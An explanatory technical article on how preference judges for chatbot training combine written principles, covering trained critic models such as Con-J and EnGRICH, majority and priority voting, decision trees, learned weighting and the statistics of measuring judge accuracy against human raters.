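They also tried having the model reason before answering, with the instruction "Let's think step-by-step". They switched from a model with no chatbot training to one already trained to be helpful, because the helpful model usually wrote better reasoning. But the reasoning typically named the better response before the model gave its final answer, so the probabilities were nearly all near 0 or 1 and no longer indicated which comparisons were close.

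As a remedy, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities to a fixed range. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each comparison and averaging the results would have taken more computation. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

With the narrower range, a label of 0.99 becomes 0.60, and the ideal score gap falls from about 4.6 to about 0.4. This keeps the preference model from becoming overconfident, but it can't restore the lost distinction between close calls and easy ones. If nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label will be 0.40 or 0.60. Reasoning made the finished chatbot slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version trained without it.

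The label for a comparison depends partly on which principle is drawn at random. Another principle might have produced 0.9 for the same two responses about the dog. The preference model is trained on many comparisons labelled under different principles, so it learns something like an average of them. Bai and colleagues found that this made its scores more robust than using one principle throughout, though they based this and several other design choices on qualitative impressions of the results.

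The finished preference model scored responses without any principles in its input. A chatbot trained on its scores for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help.

### Judges trained to give reasons

Bai and colleagues prompted their model to reason. A more recent approach is to train a model to write good reasons before its verdict, using human labels to decide which judgments to reward. These judges are generative reward models of the kind mentioned earlier, and most don't use a constitution.

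In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) built a language-model judge called Con-J. They prompt it to choose the better of two answers based on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The model writes a rationale and then gives the number of the better answer.

To create training data, Ye and colleagues had the untrained model judge each comparison eight times and sorted the judgments by whether they matched the human label. If all eight judgments choose the same answer, there are no opposing judgments to pair, so the researchers also used a prompt that tells the model which answer is better and asks it to write a judgment supporting that answer. Giving the model a correct hint once and an incorrect hint once produces a pair with opposite verdicts.

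They then trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect judgments with a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, but here the two competing texts are judgments, and the score of a judgment $j$ is

$$r(j) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_0(j)}$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the probability that the model now gives to writing that judgment, $\pi_0(j)$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\eta$ is a constant. Training therefore makes correct judgments more probable, and incorrect ones less probable, relative to where the model started.

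Ye and colleagues found that training a model only to imitate correct judgments wasn't enough. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" may be correct for one comparison, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be correct for the next. A model can therefore learn to write such sentences without learning to check which answer has the errors. Contrasting correct and incorrect judgments of the same comparison makes this shortcut harder to learn.

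They trained Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on their own commercial datasets. These contained about 120,000 comparisons in creative writing and 50,000 each in mathematics and code. They report that Con-J predicted labels better than both GPT-4o and a score-giving model trained on the same data, in all three domains. Training also made its rationales more accurate, and Con-J was less prone to pick up biases in the data than the score-giving model.

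They attribute this last result partly to the judge learning to write a rationale as well as a verdict, and partly to its staying closer to the original language model, which they assume starts out nearer to human values than a random network would. This seems plausible for biases peculiar to one dataset, but these factors offer little protection against a bias that the language model already shares with the raters, such as a preference for long answers.

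Con-J's training sorts judgments only by their verdicts, so it can reinforce bad reasoning. With two possible answers, a model can write a poor rationale and still be right half the time by luck, and training then reinforces it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this by also training on the quality of the rationale.

They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From these critiques, a second model learned to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a particular comparison should cover. A third model compared the judge's critique with the checklist and marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

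$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

An incorrect point lowers a critique's score more than a missing one. A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores $6/(6+1+2)$, or 0.67.

The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1+\lambda q$ for a right one, where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts. Li and colleagues chose this reward to stop the judge from learning to earn points for its critiques while getting the verdicts wrong. When every attempt at a comparison is wrong, the judge revises one of them. It sees the marked checklist but isn't told which response the rater preferred. The checklist writer and the checker are needed only during training.

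This table shows the average accuracy on seven test sets, with the judge built on each of two open models:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Supervising the critiques raised the score by about three percentage points over rewarding the verdict alone. UniRRM, a public 14-billion-parameter judge, averaged 71.2% on the same tests, but it has different training data and a different underlying model.

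The critiques also improved, but many remained poor. GPT-5.5 compared the larger judge model's critiques with human ones and classed 17% of the critiques that accompanied correct verdicts as unreliable, compared with 26% without the critique reward. So even when a verdict is right, a sensible-looking rationale is weak evidence that the judge reached it for good reasons.

Li and colleagues also used the judges to train a small chatbot. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the judge rewarded only for correct verdicts, and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge. A judge's accuracy on labelled comparisons may therefore understate how much better critiques help when the judge is used to train another model.

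Of the systems Li and colleagues discuss, Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the most like a judge with a constitution. One part writes a rubric, or list of criteria, and another takes the rubric as input and gives the verdict. The two parts train in turns, and the rubric writer learns only from whether the verdicts match the preference labels. Li and colleagues didn't test Rubric-ARM. Unlike EnGRICH, it needs both parts every time it judges a comparison. Its rubric can also change between comparisons, so no single list shows what the judge rewards in general.

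### The cost in model calls

A whole-list judge needs $N$ calls to the language model for $N$ comparisons. An annotator model that votes on one principle per call needs $N \times d$ calls for a constitution with $d$ principles. Putting $b$ principles in each prompt reduces this to $N \times d/b$, with $d/b$ rounded up.

| Method | Number of calls | With 1,000 comparisons and 30 principles |
|---|---|---|
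| Whole list, one verdict | $N$ | 1,000 |
| One random principle per comparison | $N$ | 1,000 |
| Votes, one principle per call | $N \times d$ | 30,000 |
| Votes, ten principles per call | $N \times d/10$ | 3,000 |

Once trained, Con-J and EnGRICH also need only one call per comparison, though each call produces more text because the model writes out its reasons. Rubric-ARM needs at least two calls, one for the rubric and one for the verdict.

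Batching saves money mainly because the model doesn't have to process the same two responses again for every principle. Suppose the responses and instructions take up 500 tokens (the word fragments providers charge by) and each principle takes up 25. To judge one comparison on 30 principles, separate calls need 15,750 tokens of input, batches of ten need 2,250, and a whole-list judge needs 1,250.

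In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, a typical ICAI run used about 10,000 calls to vote on 100 candidate principles, or roughly ten votes per call. The whole-list judge used about 1,000 calls per run. They estimate that all of the roughly 350,000 calls behind their published results cost about $250, so voting is affordable for research on this scale. The cost would matter more to a company judging millions of responses.

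Voting can also require fewer model calls when someone is still choosing the constitution, because the votes can be reused. Clifford and colleagues build theirs by repeatedly adding whichever principle most improves the majority vote on the training data. Picking 30 principles from 100 this way means trying 2,565 lists. With 800 training comparisons, a whole-list judge would need about two million calls to test every list. The annotator model needs about 8,000 calls to cast every vote once, in batches of ten, and a program can then test each list by counting votes.

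## How do voting rules and decision trees combine the principles?

Once the annotator model has voted, ordinary code can produce the verdicts. The votes form a table with one row per comparison and one column per principle. Writing a vote for A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and "not applicable" as 0 lets a program do arithmetic on them.

The table below shows an invented example with three principles: select the response that is more accurate (P1), more complete (P2) or shorter (P3). The last two columns give the verdicts of two voting rules, with wrong verdicts in bold.

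| Comparison | P1: accurate | P2: complete | P3: shorter | Rater's label | Majority vote | Priority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | A | A | A |
| 2 | + | − | − | A | **B** | A |
| 3 | − | + | + | B | **A** | B |
| 4 | 0 | + | − | A | A | A |
| 5 | 0 | − | + | B | **A** | B |
| 6 | 0 | + | + | A | A | A |
| 7 | − | − | + | B | B | B |
| 8 | + | − | + | B | **A** | **A** |
| Correct | | | | | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

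### Majority vote and priority vote

Majority vote adds up each row and picks A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Ties go to A in the version Clifford and colleagues use. In comparison 3, response B is more accurate, but A is more complete and shorter, so A wrongly wins by two votes to one. In comparison 5, the accuracy principle doesn't apply and the other two cancel out, so the tie goes to A, which is also wrong. Majority vote does no better than chance here.

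The trouble comes from P3, the principle favouring shorter responses, which is right in only one of eight votes. The accuracy principle is right in four of five (80%) and the completeness principle in six of eight (75%). Majority vote gives P3 the same weight as the others and can't reverse its votes.

Priority vote ranks the principles by their accuracy on the training data, and the highest-ranked principle that applies decides alone. P1 settles five comparisons and P2 settles the other three. P3 has no influence because P2 applies to every comparison. The only error is in comparison 8, where A is more accurate but the rater preferred B.

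People use rules much like these. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "tallying" heuristic, which counts the features in favour of each option, and the "prominent feature" heuristic, which follows the most important feature on which the options differ. In an earlier study that the paper cites, some people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney described using tallying. People rating chatbot answers may not do the same.

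Priority vote depends on its ranking, and the accuracies used to rank the principles may come from very few votes. In the earlier table of ten comparisons, the principle about code examples was right in its only vote, so it would rank first. It doesn't apply to the wine-stain comparison, so the numbered-list principle, at 75%, would decide for B. The principle about answering every part of the question wouldn't affect the result, although its accuracy came from twice as many votes.

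Real constitutions can have this problem on a larger scale. In the DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval described earlier, at least half of the 30 ICAI principles would tie for first place, mostly based on one or two votes each. Any of these could overrule a broad, well-tested principle on a new comparison. One remedy is to penalise rarely used principles in the ranking, as Bell and colleagues do.

### Choosing principles that vote well together

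The principles that perform best individually don't necessarily make the best majority vote. Clifford and colleagues use a greedy program that keeps adding whichever principle most improves the majority vote on the training data until it has 30.

Suppose the discoverer had proposed "longer" instead of "shorter" for the invented table, which reverses every sign in the P3 column. The greedy program would pick "longer" first, because it matches seven of the eight labels. Adding the completeness principle keeps the score at seven, while adding the accuracy principle would lower it to six, so completeness comes second. Accuracy comes third and corrects the remaining error, in comparison 3. The three principles together match all eight labels, although comparison 6 is a tie that happens to be resolved correctly.

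With the original principle about shorter responses, the program would score higher if it stopped early. Accuracy and completeness get six of eight, separately or together, and adding the third principle lowers the score to four. But the procedure has no rule for stopping before it reaches the chosen number of principles. Clifford and colleagues found a milder decline on Chatbot Arena, where majority vote became less accurate once a constitution had more than 20 to 30 principles. They attribute this to weaker principles outvoting better ones.

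ICAI's default ranking scores each principle separately, so it tends to select near-duplicates. In one list of ICAI+ principles for AlpacaEval, five of the top ten are about giving specific or concrete examples or details. A majority vote could in effect count the same criterion five times. The greedy program is less likely to add a near-duplicate, because it would make mostly the same mistakes as the original, and more likely to add a principle that votes differently from the others where they are wrong.

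Clifford and colleagues found that choosing principles greedily for priority vote also produced several similar principles, each covering a few comparisons that the others missed.

Greedy selection for majority vote gives a more varied list, but there is little sign that it gives better predictions:

| Principles | Selection | Majority vote, training | Majority vote, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | Greedy | 70.5% | 61.5% |
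| ICAI | Individual ranking | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| ICAI+ | Greedy | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| ICAI+ | Individual ranking | 69.4% | 65.9% |

Clifford and colleagues suggest that greedy selection may slightly overfit, meaning that it picks up chance patterns in the training votes that don't recur in new comparisons. This would be unsurprising, since at every step the program picks the highest-scoring of dozens of candidates, and some high scores will be due to luck. The differences on the test data are also well within the margins of error, so the main reason to prefer the greedy list is that readers learn more from it.

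### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and each vote determines which principle it checks next. To grow one, a program looks for the split that best separates the comparisons labelled A from those labelled B. A common way to measure this is Gini impurity, which is the default in scikit-learn, the software library that Clifford and colleagues used. If a share $p$ of the comparisons in a group have the label A, the group's impurity is

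$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all the labels are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

The invented table has four labels of each kind, so its impurity is 0.5. Splitting on P3 puts the three comparisons where B is shorter into one group. All three have the label A, so the group's impurity is 0. The other group has one A and four Bs, and its impurity is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The average, weighted by group size, is

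$$\tfrac{3}{8} \times 0 + \tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.32 = 0.20$$

The best split on the accuracy principle would give 0.33, and the split on completeness would give 0.375. The tree therefore splits first on the principle whose votes are most often wrong, because reversing them predicts the label very well.

The program then splits the mixed group in the same way until every group has only one kind of label. The finished tree has four leaves, which are the end points that give a verdict:

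- If B is shorter, pick A.
- If A is shorter and B is more complete, pick B.
- If A is shorter and more complete, but B is more accurate, pick B.
- If A is shorter and more complete, and the accuracy principle doesn't favour B, pick A.

This tree gets all eight comparisons right. Its first split alone, which picks the longer response, matches seven of the eight labels, as many as priority vote. The two voting rules wouldn't show this. It matters to anyone planning to train a chatbot on these labels, because rewarding length explains them about as well as rewarding accuracy and completeness. The tree can't show which of these the raters had in mind. The longer response was also more complete in five of the eight comparisons, so the raters may have cared about length only indirectly, or not at all.

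The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last two leaves contain only one comparison each (comparisons 3 and 6), and a single careless rating could have produced the split between them. A program that can keep splitting will often find some principle that separates two awkward cases, especially with 30 principles to choose from. The usual precautions are to limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of comparisons in each leaf, and check accuracy on comparisons not used to grow the tree.

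Another fault of the tree is that its choice can depend on the order of the responses. If the two responses in comparison 6 are swapped, the votes become (0, −, −) and the correct label becomes B, but the tree's first rule still picks A, the response it rejected before. Cousins and colleagues make it an axiom of their models that the order of the options shouldn't affect the choice. Clifford and colleagues reduce the problem by swapping A and B in their data and reversing the votes to match. If the invented table contains both orders of all eight comparisons, the same procedure grows a tree with six leaves that picks the same response in either order. Majority vote depends on order only in ties, which go to whichever response is labelled A.

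The tree does better in this example mostly because it can reverse a principle. Majority vote also gets all eight right if "longer" replaces "shorter", but somebody has to notice that the principle needs reversing.

### Adding many small trees together

A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors that remain after the previous ones. Clifford and colleagues used the program LightGBM for this.

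On the invented table, the model could start by giving every comparison a 0.5 probability that its label is A. The first small tree might again split on P3. With a typical step size of 0.1, it would raise the probability to about 0.55 for the three comparisons where B is shorter and lower it to about 0.47 for the other five. Comparison 6 now has the largest error, because its label is A but its probability fell, so it has more influence on how the next tree is fitted. After many such steps, the model adds up all the trees' outputs for a new comparison, converts the total to a probability, and picks A if that probability is above 0.5.

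Small trees can also reproduce majority vote exactly. Each principle gets one tree, which outputs +1, −1 or 0 depending on the vote, and the sum of the outputs is the net vote count. For 31 principles, this takes 31 trees with three leaves each. But a boosted model can contain hundreds of trees, and then nobody can trace how it reached a verdict the way they could with the four rules above.

### Why a small tree can't count votes

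In experiments by Clifford and colleagues, single decision trees were on average less accurate than majority vote, while LightGBM was roughly level with it. A single tree needs an enormous number of leaves to represent majority vote, which they suggest is part of the reason for its lower accuracy.

Suppose the number of principles, $d$, is odd and each principle's vote is A or B, so ties are impossible. The tree then needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves, which can be proved in four steps.

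1. There are $2^d$ possible patterns of votes. By symmetry, A has the majority in half of them, which is $2^{d-1}$ patterns.
2. Consider any leaf where the tree picks A. On the way to that leaf, the tree must have found at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. With fewer, all the unchecked principles could vote for B and give B the majority, and the tree would still pick A.
3. At most $(d-1)/2$ principles therefore remain unchecked at that leaf. Each can vote either way, so at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ patterns lead there.
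4. The leaves that pick A must together cover all $2^{d-1}$ patterns from the first step. The number of such leaves is therefore at least

$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$$

Allowing "not applicable" votes doesn't help, because a tree that is right for every pattern must still be right for the patterns in which every principle votes.

Priority vote needs far fewer leaves than majority vote. The tree checks the top-ranked principle and stops if it votes for A or B, which takes two leaves. If the principle doesn't apply, the tree moves on to the next one. With $d$ principles, this gives two leaves per principle plus one for comparisons where none applies, for a total of $2d+1$. With 31 principles, priority vote needs 63 leaves and majority vote needs at least 32,768.

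The proof gives only a lower limit, and the true figure for majority vote is much higher. An exact tree has to keep checking votes until one side has 16 votes, which can happen in about 601 million different sequences. Checking the principles in a different order doesn't help, since they all count equally. The largest training sets in these experiments had 800 comparisons, so no tree grown from them could come close to that size.

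A small tree must therefore leave out most of the constitution. A tree with two-way splits and a maximum depth of three checks at most three principles for any one comparison and contains at most seven in total. If the constitution has 31 principles, at least 24 would have no influence on any verdict.

This matters most when there are many weak principles. Suppose 31 principles vote on every comparison, each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right about 71% of the time. A tree that uses only three of the votes per comparison can't do better than about 57%, however well it chooses them. Real principles overlap a lot, so the actual loss should be smaller.

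The proof also covers only trees that reproduce majority vote for every possible pattern, but a tree might do well enough on the patterns that actually occur. If raters let one consideration override the others, a small tree may even suit them better. The trees that Clifford and colleagues grew from ICAI+ principles behaved much like priority vote, agreeing with it on 95.5% of test comparisons and with majority vote on 83.7%.

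Cousins and colleagues ran a more direct test with a simulated person who gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life from a kidney, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who has waited more than six years. Random noise makes the person's choices less predictable. A decision tree trained on the simulated choices predicted 68% of new ones, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, predicted 74%. The researchers' own model, which learns how each feature contributes and adds up the contributions, predicted 76%.

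They found a similar gap with real people choosing between kidney patients. Trees averaged 83% and logistic regression 90% in a study of 15 participants, and 79% and 89% in another study of 40. The researchers trained a separate model for each person, and a tree may need more choices to learn from than one person provides, so the gap doesn't prove that people add up features. Still, it suggests that a tree can describe someone's choices poorly even when there are only four or five features.

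### Combining scores from rubric judges

Majority vote gives every principle the same weight, but a program can learn the weights instead. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten language-model judges in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Each judge has a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness, and gives a single response a score from 0 to 4. Unlike a vote for the better of two responses, each score shows how good a response is on one quality.

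One of their two methods is a generalised additive model. It learns a separate curve $s_j$ for each judge and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_{10}(x_{10})$$

Here $x_j$ is the score from judge $j$. A curve can capture a preference that levels off. For example, clarity might matter a lot between scores of 1 and 2 but hardly at all between 3 and 4. Plotting the ten curves shows what each judge contributes. The other method is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It can also learn that one score matters more when another is low, but it is harder to interpret.

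They tested both on 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, keeping a fifth of them for testing. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for:

| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Average of ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |

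The additive model predicts almost as well as the network, which helps anyone who wants to understand the verdicts. But linear regression had already achieved more than half of the network's improvement over the plain average, so the additive model's curves added only a little. $R^2$ also penalises predictions that are on the wrong scale. Correcting the scale needn't change which of two responses scores higher, so these gains may not improve predictions of choices.

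The labels also came from a language model, which played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each answer was labelled with the score from one character chosen at random. When Sprejer and colleagues instead averaged the scores of all 14 characters, the additive model's $R^2$ rose from 0.575 to 0.695. Changing the labels made more difference than replacing the plain average with a learned model. The researchers acknowledge that the test is somewhat circular because language models both judge the answers and simulate the people.

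Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked as the most important judges, and honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth as the least important. Sprejer and colleagues consider the low ranking of harmlessness a safety concern. But they measure importance as one minus a p-value, which reflects confidence that a judge has some effect rather than the size of the effect. Harmlessness may also have ranked low because few of the answers were harmful.

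Learned weights helped when judges became too generous or too strict. When the researchers distorted the judges' scores in several ways, the $R^2$ of the plain average fell by up to 40%, while that of the learned models stayed fairly stable. A learned model can adjust to each judge's scale, but the plain average treats a 3 from a generous judge the same as a 3 from a strict one.

### Trees over rated attributes

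Decision trees can use scores too. Min Li (2025), for the open-source project RLHFlow, trained trees on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each pair, the tree's inputs are the differences between the two responses' ratings. The program chooses splits that reduce log-loss, the penalty used to train Bradley-Terry models, and each leaf gives the share of its comparisons in which the first response won. Trees with a depth of three did best in tests on separate data.

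Li grew one tree from human preferences and others from the preferences of language models judging the same pairs. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both had helpfulness at the top, followed by correctness and then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity at the top. This preference for length would be a good reason not to use that model's verdicts as training labels.

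The human tree is less revealing because HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness as the overall helpfulness of the response, which is very close to asking which response is better. Like the principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer", helpfulness predicts the choice without explaining much about it.

New responses have no ratings, so a judge must predict the ratings before it can predict a preference. Li retrained the last layer of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an existing reward model, to predict the five ratings. A decision tree of depth three then used the differences between two responses' predicted ratings to choose the preferred one. In January 2025 this system scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 94.3 for the original model. The same method raised the score of a smaller Llama-based model from 93.1 to 94.5.

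These results show that adding a small tree needn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show that the tree caused the improvement. The retraining had also given the model new information from HelpSteer2, and Li reports no test that separates the effect of the tree from the effect of that information. The system is also only partly interpretable. A reader can follow the path from five ratings to a verdict, but the ratings come from a 27-billion-parameter network, and the tree doesn't explain why a response got a low rating for correctness.

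### Earlier reward trees for control tasks

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) had already used trees to learn rewards for a simulated aircraft, which they trained to follow another aircraft, chase it, or approach a runway. A program with a known reward function compared whole flights in place of a person, and their method used the comparisons to estimate a score for each flight. It then grew a tree that sorted individual moments of flight by features such as altitude and distance. Each leaf had a fixed reward, based on the scores of the flights that passed through it.

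An earlier version of the method chose splits that grouped moments with similar estimated rewards. Bewley and colleagues instead chose splits that directly reduced the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and this worked better. They measured the result on a scale where 0 means the aircraft flies as well as one trained on the true reward and 1 means it flies no better than random. On the following task, the median was 0.28 with the old splits, 0.12 with the new ones, and 0.00 with a neural network in place of the tree. On the landing task, the medians were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01.

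The trees had only about 20 leaves, so the researchers could inspect them. One tree for the chasing task had learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50, which was part of the true reward. It also had a leaf containing a single moment when the aircraft was far from its target, and the leaf gave that moment credit for the whole of an otherwise excellent flight. A neural network could make a similar mistake, which would be much harder to find.

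In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) tried to keep a decision tree's structure but train it like a neural network. Their tree gives each input a probability of going left or right at each branch, whereas an ordinary tree sends it only one way. Because these probabilities can be adjusted gradually, the whole tree can be trained together on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one.

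Their simplest task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The true reward required the pole to stay nearly upright and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre. A tree with four leaves learned the rule about the pole, but when the researchers inspected it, they found no clear limit on the cart's position. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the comparisons contained little information about that limit. A cart trained on this reward still performed well from the usual starting position, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the missing limit.

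Averaging over every leaf makes the tree easier to train but harder to interpret, since no single path determines the reward. Kalra and Brown could restore a single path by using only the most probable leaf, but the reward would then jump from one value to another, which can make it harder for a machine to learn from.

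## How is predictive accuracy measured, and what should it be compared with?

A voting rule, a decision tree and a language model that reads the whole constitution all give the same kind of output, A or B, so one measure can score them all. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the judge's verdict matches the rater's label. For $n$ comparisons with labels $y_i$ and verdicts $\hat{y}_i$, Clifford and colleagues write it as

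$$RA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. A judge that matches 260 of 400 labels scores 65%. It's hard to tell whether 65% is good without knowing how often people agree with one another on those comparisons and what a much simpler method would have scored.

### The three main datasets

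AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of chatbot answers to everyday instructions. The human votes come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), whose researchers tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. According to *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), 645 of the pairs have four votes each and the other three have five or six.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, a tie or "both bad", and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

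PRISM records 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people from varied backgrounds had with 21 language models. Many of the conversations concern values or controversial subjects.

### Testing on new comparisons

The discoverer uses labels, as does any program that ranks principles, selects them or grows a tree, so researchers need to set aside some comparisons for testing before any of these steps. Clifford and colleagues used 520 AlpacaEval comparisons for training and 128 for testing. For each of the other two datasets, they used 800 for training and 400 for testing.

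Measuring accuracy only on the training comparisons can reverse a conclusion about which judge is better. With ICAI principles, majority vote beat the language-model judge by about three points on the training comparisons but lost to it by about four on the test comparisons. Majority vote's accuracy was the most likely to drop because greedy selection chooses principles to raise its accuracy on the training comparisons.

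Findeis and colleagues report a more extreme case. They fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on each of their three synthetic datasets and tested it on the same 30 comparisons it was trained on. It scored 100% every time, even when the labels favoured bad answers. On AlpacaEval with reversed labels, where the test comparisons were not in its training data, it scored 38%.

The personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users were also tested only on the choices used to produce them. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 10 of one user's 12 choices and 8 of the other's 9. With each user's own constitution, it matched an average of 11.2 and 8.5. Findeis and colleagues consider this test acceptable because they wanted to describe existing choices, but it provides very weak evidence of how well the constitutions would predict the users' future choices.

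Researchers can also fit a judge to the test set without meaning to. If they try five constitution lengths and report the best test score, they have used the test labels to choose the length.

### Swapping A and B

Language models sometimes favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose 60% of the labels in a test set are A. A judge that always answers "A" scores 60%, whatever the responses contain. If the researchers swap the order of the responses in a random half of the comparisons, and swap the labels to match, the judge's expected score falls to 50%.

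Random swapping is cheap, and AlpacaEval's software does it by default. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, instead judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of model calls but also reveals how often the order decides the verdict. When a judge changes its choice after a swap, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If this happens in 20% of pairs and the overall accuracy is 66%, the judge must be right on 70% of the pairs where its choice is stable:

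$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66$$

Judging 128 comparisons in both orders gives 256 verdicts, but it doesn't double the effective size of the test, because there are still only 128 human labels.

### How much of a score is luck?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the comparisons are independent and the judge's true accuracy is $p$, the 95% margin is approximately

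$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points either way with 128 comparisons and about 5 with 400. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,200 comparisons. Findeis and colleagues' main AlpacaEval test used 65 comparisons, which gives a margin of nearly 12 points.

The margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two judges depends on how often they disagree, because exactly one of them matches the label in each disagreement. Clifford and colleagues found that the language-model judge and majority vote disagreed on about 27% of comparisons when both used ICAI principles. At that rate, the margin is about 5 percentage points with 400 comparisons and 9 with 128. Most gaps between executors on a single dataset are smaller than this.

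Averaging over runs makes an accuracy estimate more precise, though by less than it may seem. Clifford and colleagues average over 18 runs, from six language models on three datasets, and give margins of error of about 2 points based on the spread of the 18 scores. But the six models answer the same 928 test comparisons. If they all got the same comparisons wrong, averaging over models wouldn't reduce the sampling error, and the margin on the overall mean would be about 3.5 points. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be about 1.4 points. The actual margin is presumably between the two.

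An average also hides differences between datasets. The language-model judge's mean of 64.5% with ICAI principles includes about 60% on Chatbot Arena and 68% on PRISM. There are only three datasets from which to estimate how the method would do on a fourth, and the margin of error calculated from their averages is about 10 points either way.

The spread between repeated runs can understate the uncertainty in a score. Findeis and colleagues describe drawing new training and test subsets for each of six runs. With a new test set of 65 comparisons each time, a score near 73% should have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, but GPT-4o's scores without a constitution had one of only 1.2 points. The six runs may have shared a single test set. If so, the reported standard deviations leave out the variation that comes from which comparisons are chosen for testing.

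### The ceiling set by disagreement

No judge can match every label if people disagree about the same comparison. A simple model assumes that each comparison has a shared answer, and that each rater's label independently departs from it with probability $e$. Two raters agree if both give the shared answer or both depart from it:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

If two raters agree 66% of the time, each rater's error rate $e$ is about 0.22. A perfect predictor of the shared answer would match only about 78% of labels, so a judge at 65% would be about 13 points below the best possible score.

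AlpacaEval's published figure for human agreement is 65.7%, which looks like a natural number to put into this formula. However, it measures how often one rater matches the majority of the other three. A majority of three is more reliable than one person, so raters must depart from the shared answer more often to bring this agreement down to 66%. The majority is right with probability

$$m = (1-e)^3 + 3e(1-e)^2$$

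and a fourth rater agrees with it with probability $(1-e)m + e(1-m)$. Setting this to 0.657 gives an $e$ of about 0.26. Two individual raters would then agree only 61% of the time, and the ceiling for predicting one person's vote would be 74%.

Findeis and colleagues used the majority of the votes as the label, rather than one person's vote, and broke ties at random. Under the same assumptions, the majority of four votes matches the shared answer 83% of the time, which is the ceiling for these labels. The ceiling can therefore differ by nine points depending on how researchers turn the same votes into labels.

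All of these figures are calculated as if every comparison were equally difficult. Suppose everyone agrees on half the comparisons and the other half are toss-ups. Two raters then agree 75% of the time, and the best possible predictor also scores 75%, but the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. In general, if a judge isn't told who the rater is, the real ceiling on predicting a single person's labels lies between the agreement rate and the formula's answer. If raters agree 66% of the time, that ceiling is between 66% and 78%.

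The model also fails when people want different things. In Findeis and colleagues' PRISM experiment, principles extracted from one group's choices tended to favour concise answers, while another group's often favoured detailed ones. If half the raters always chose the shorter answer and the other half always chose the longer one, two random raters would agree half the time, and the formula would give a ceiling of 50%. But a judge given each rater's group could match every label.

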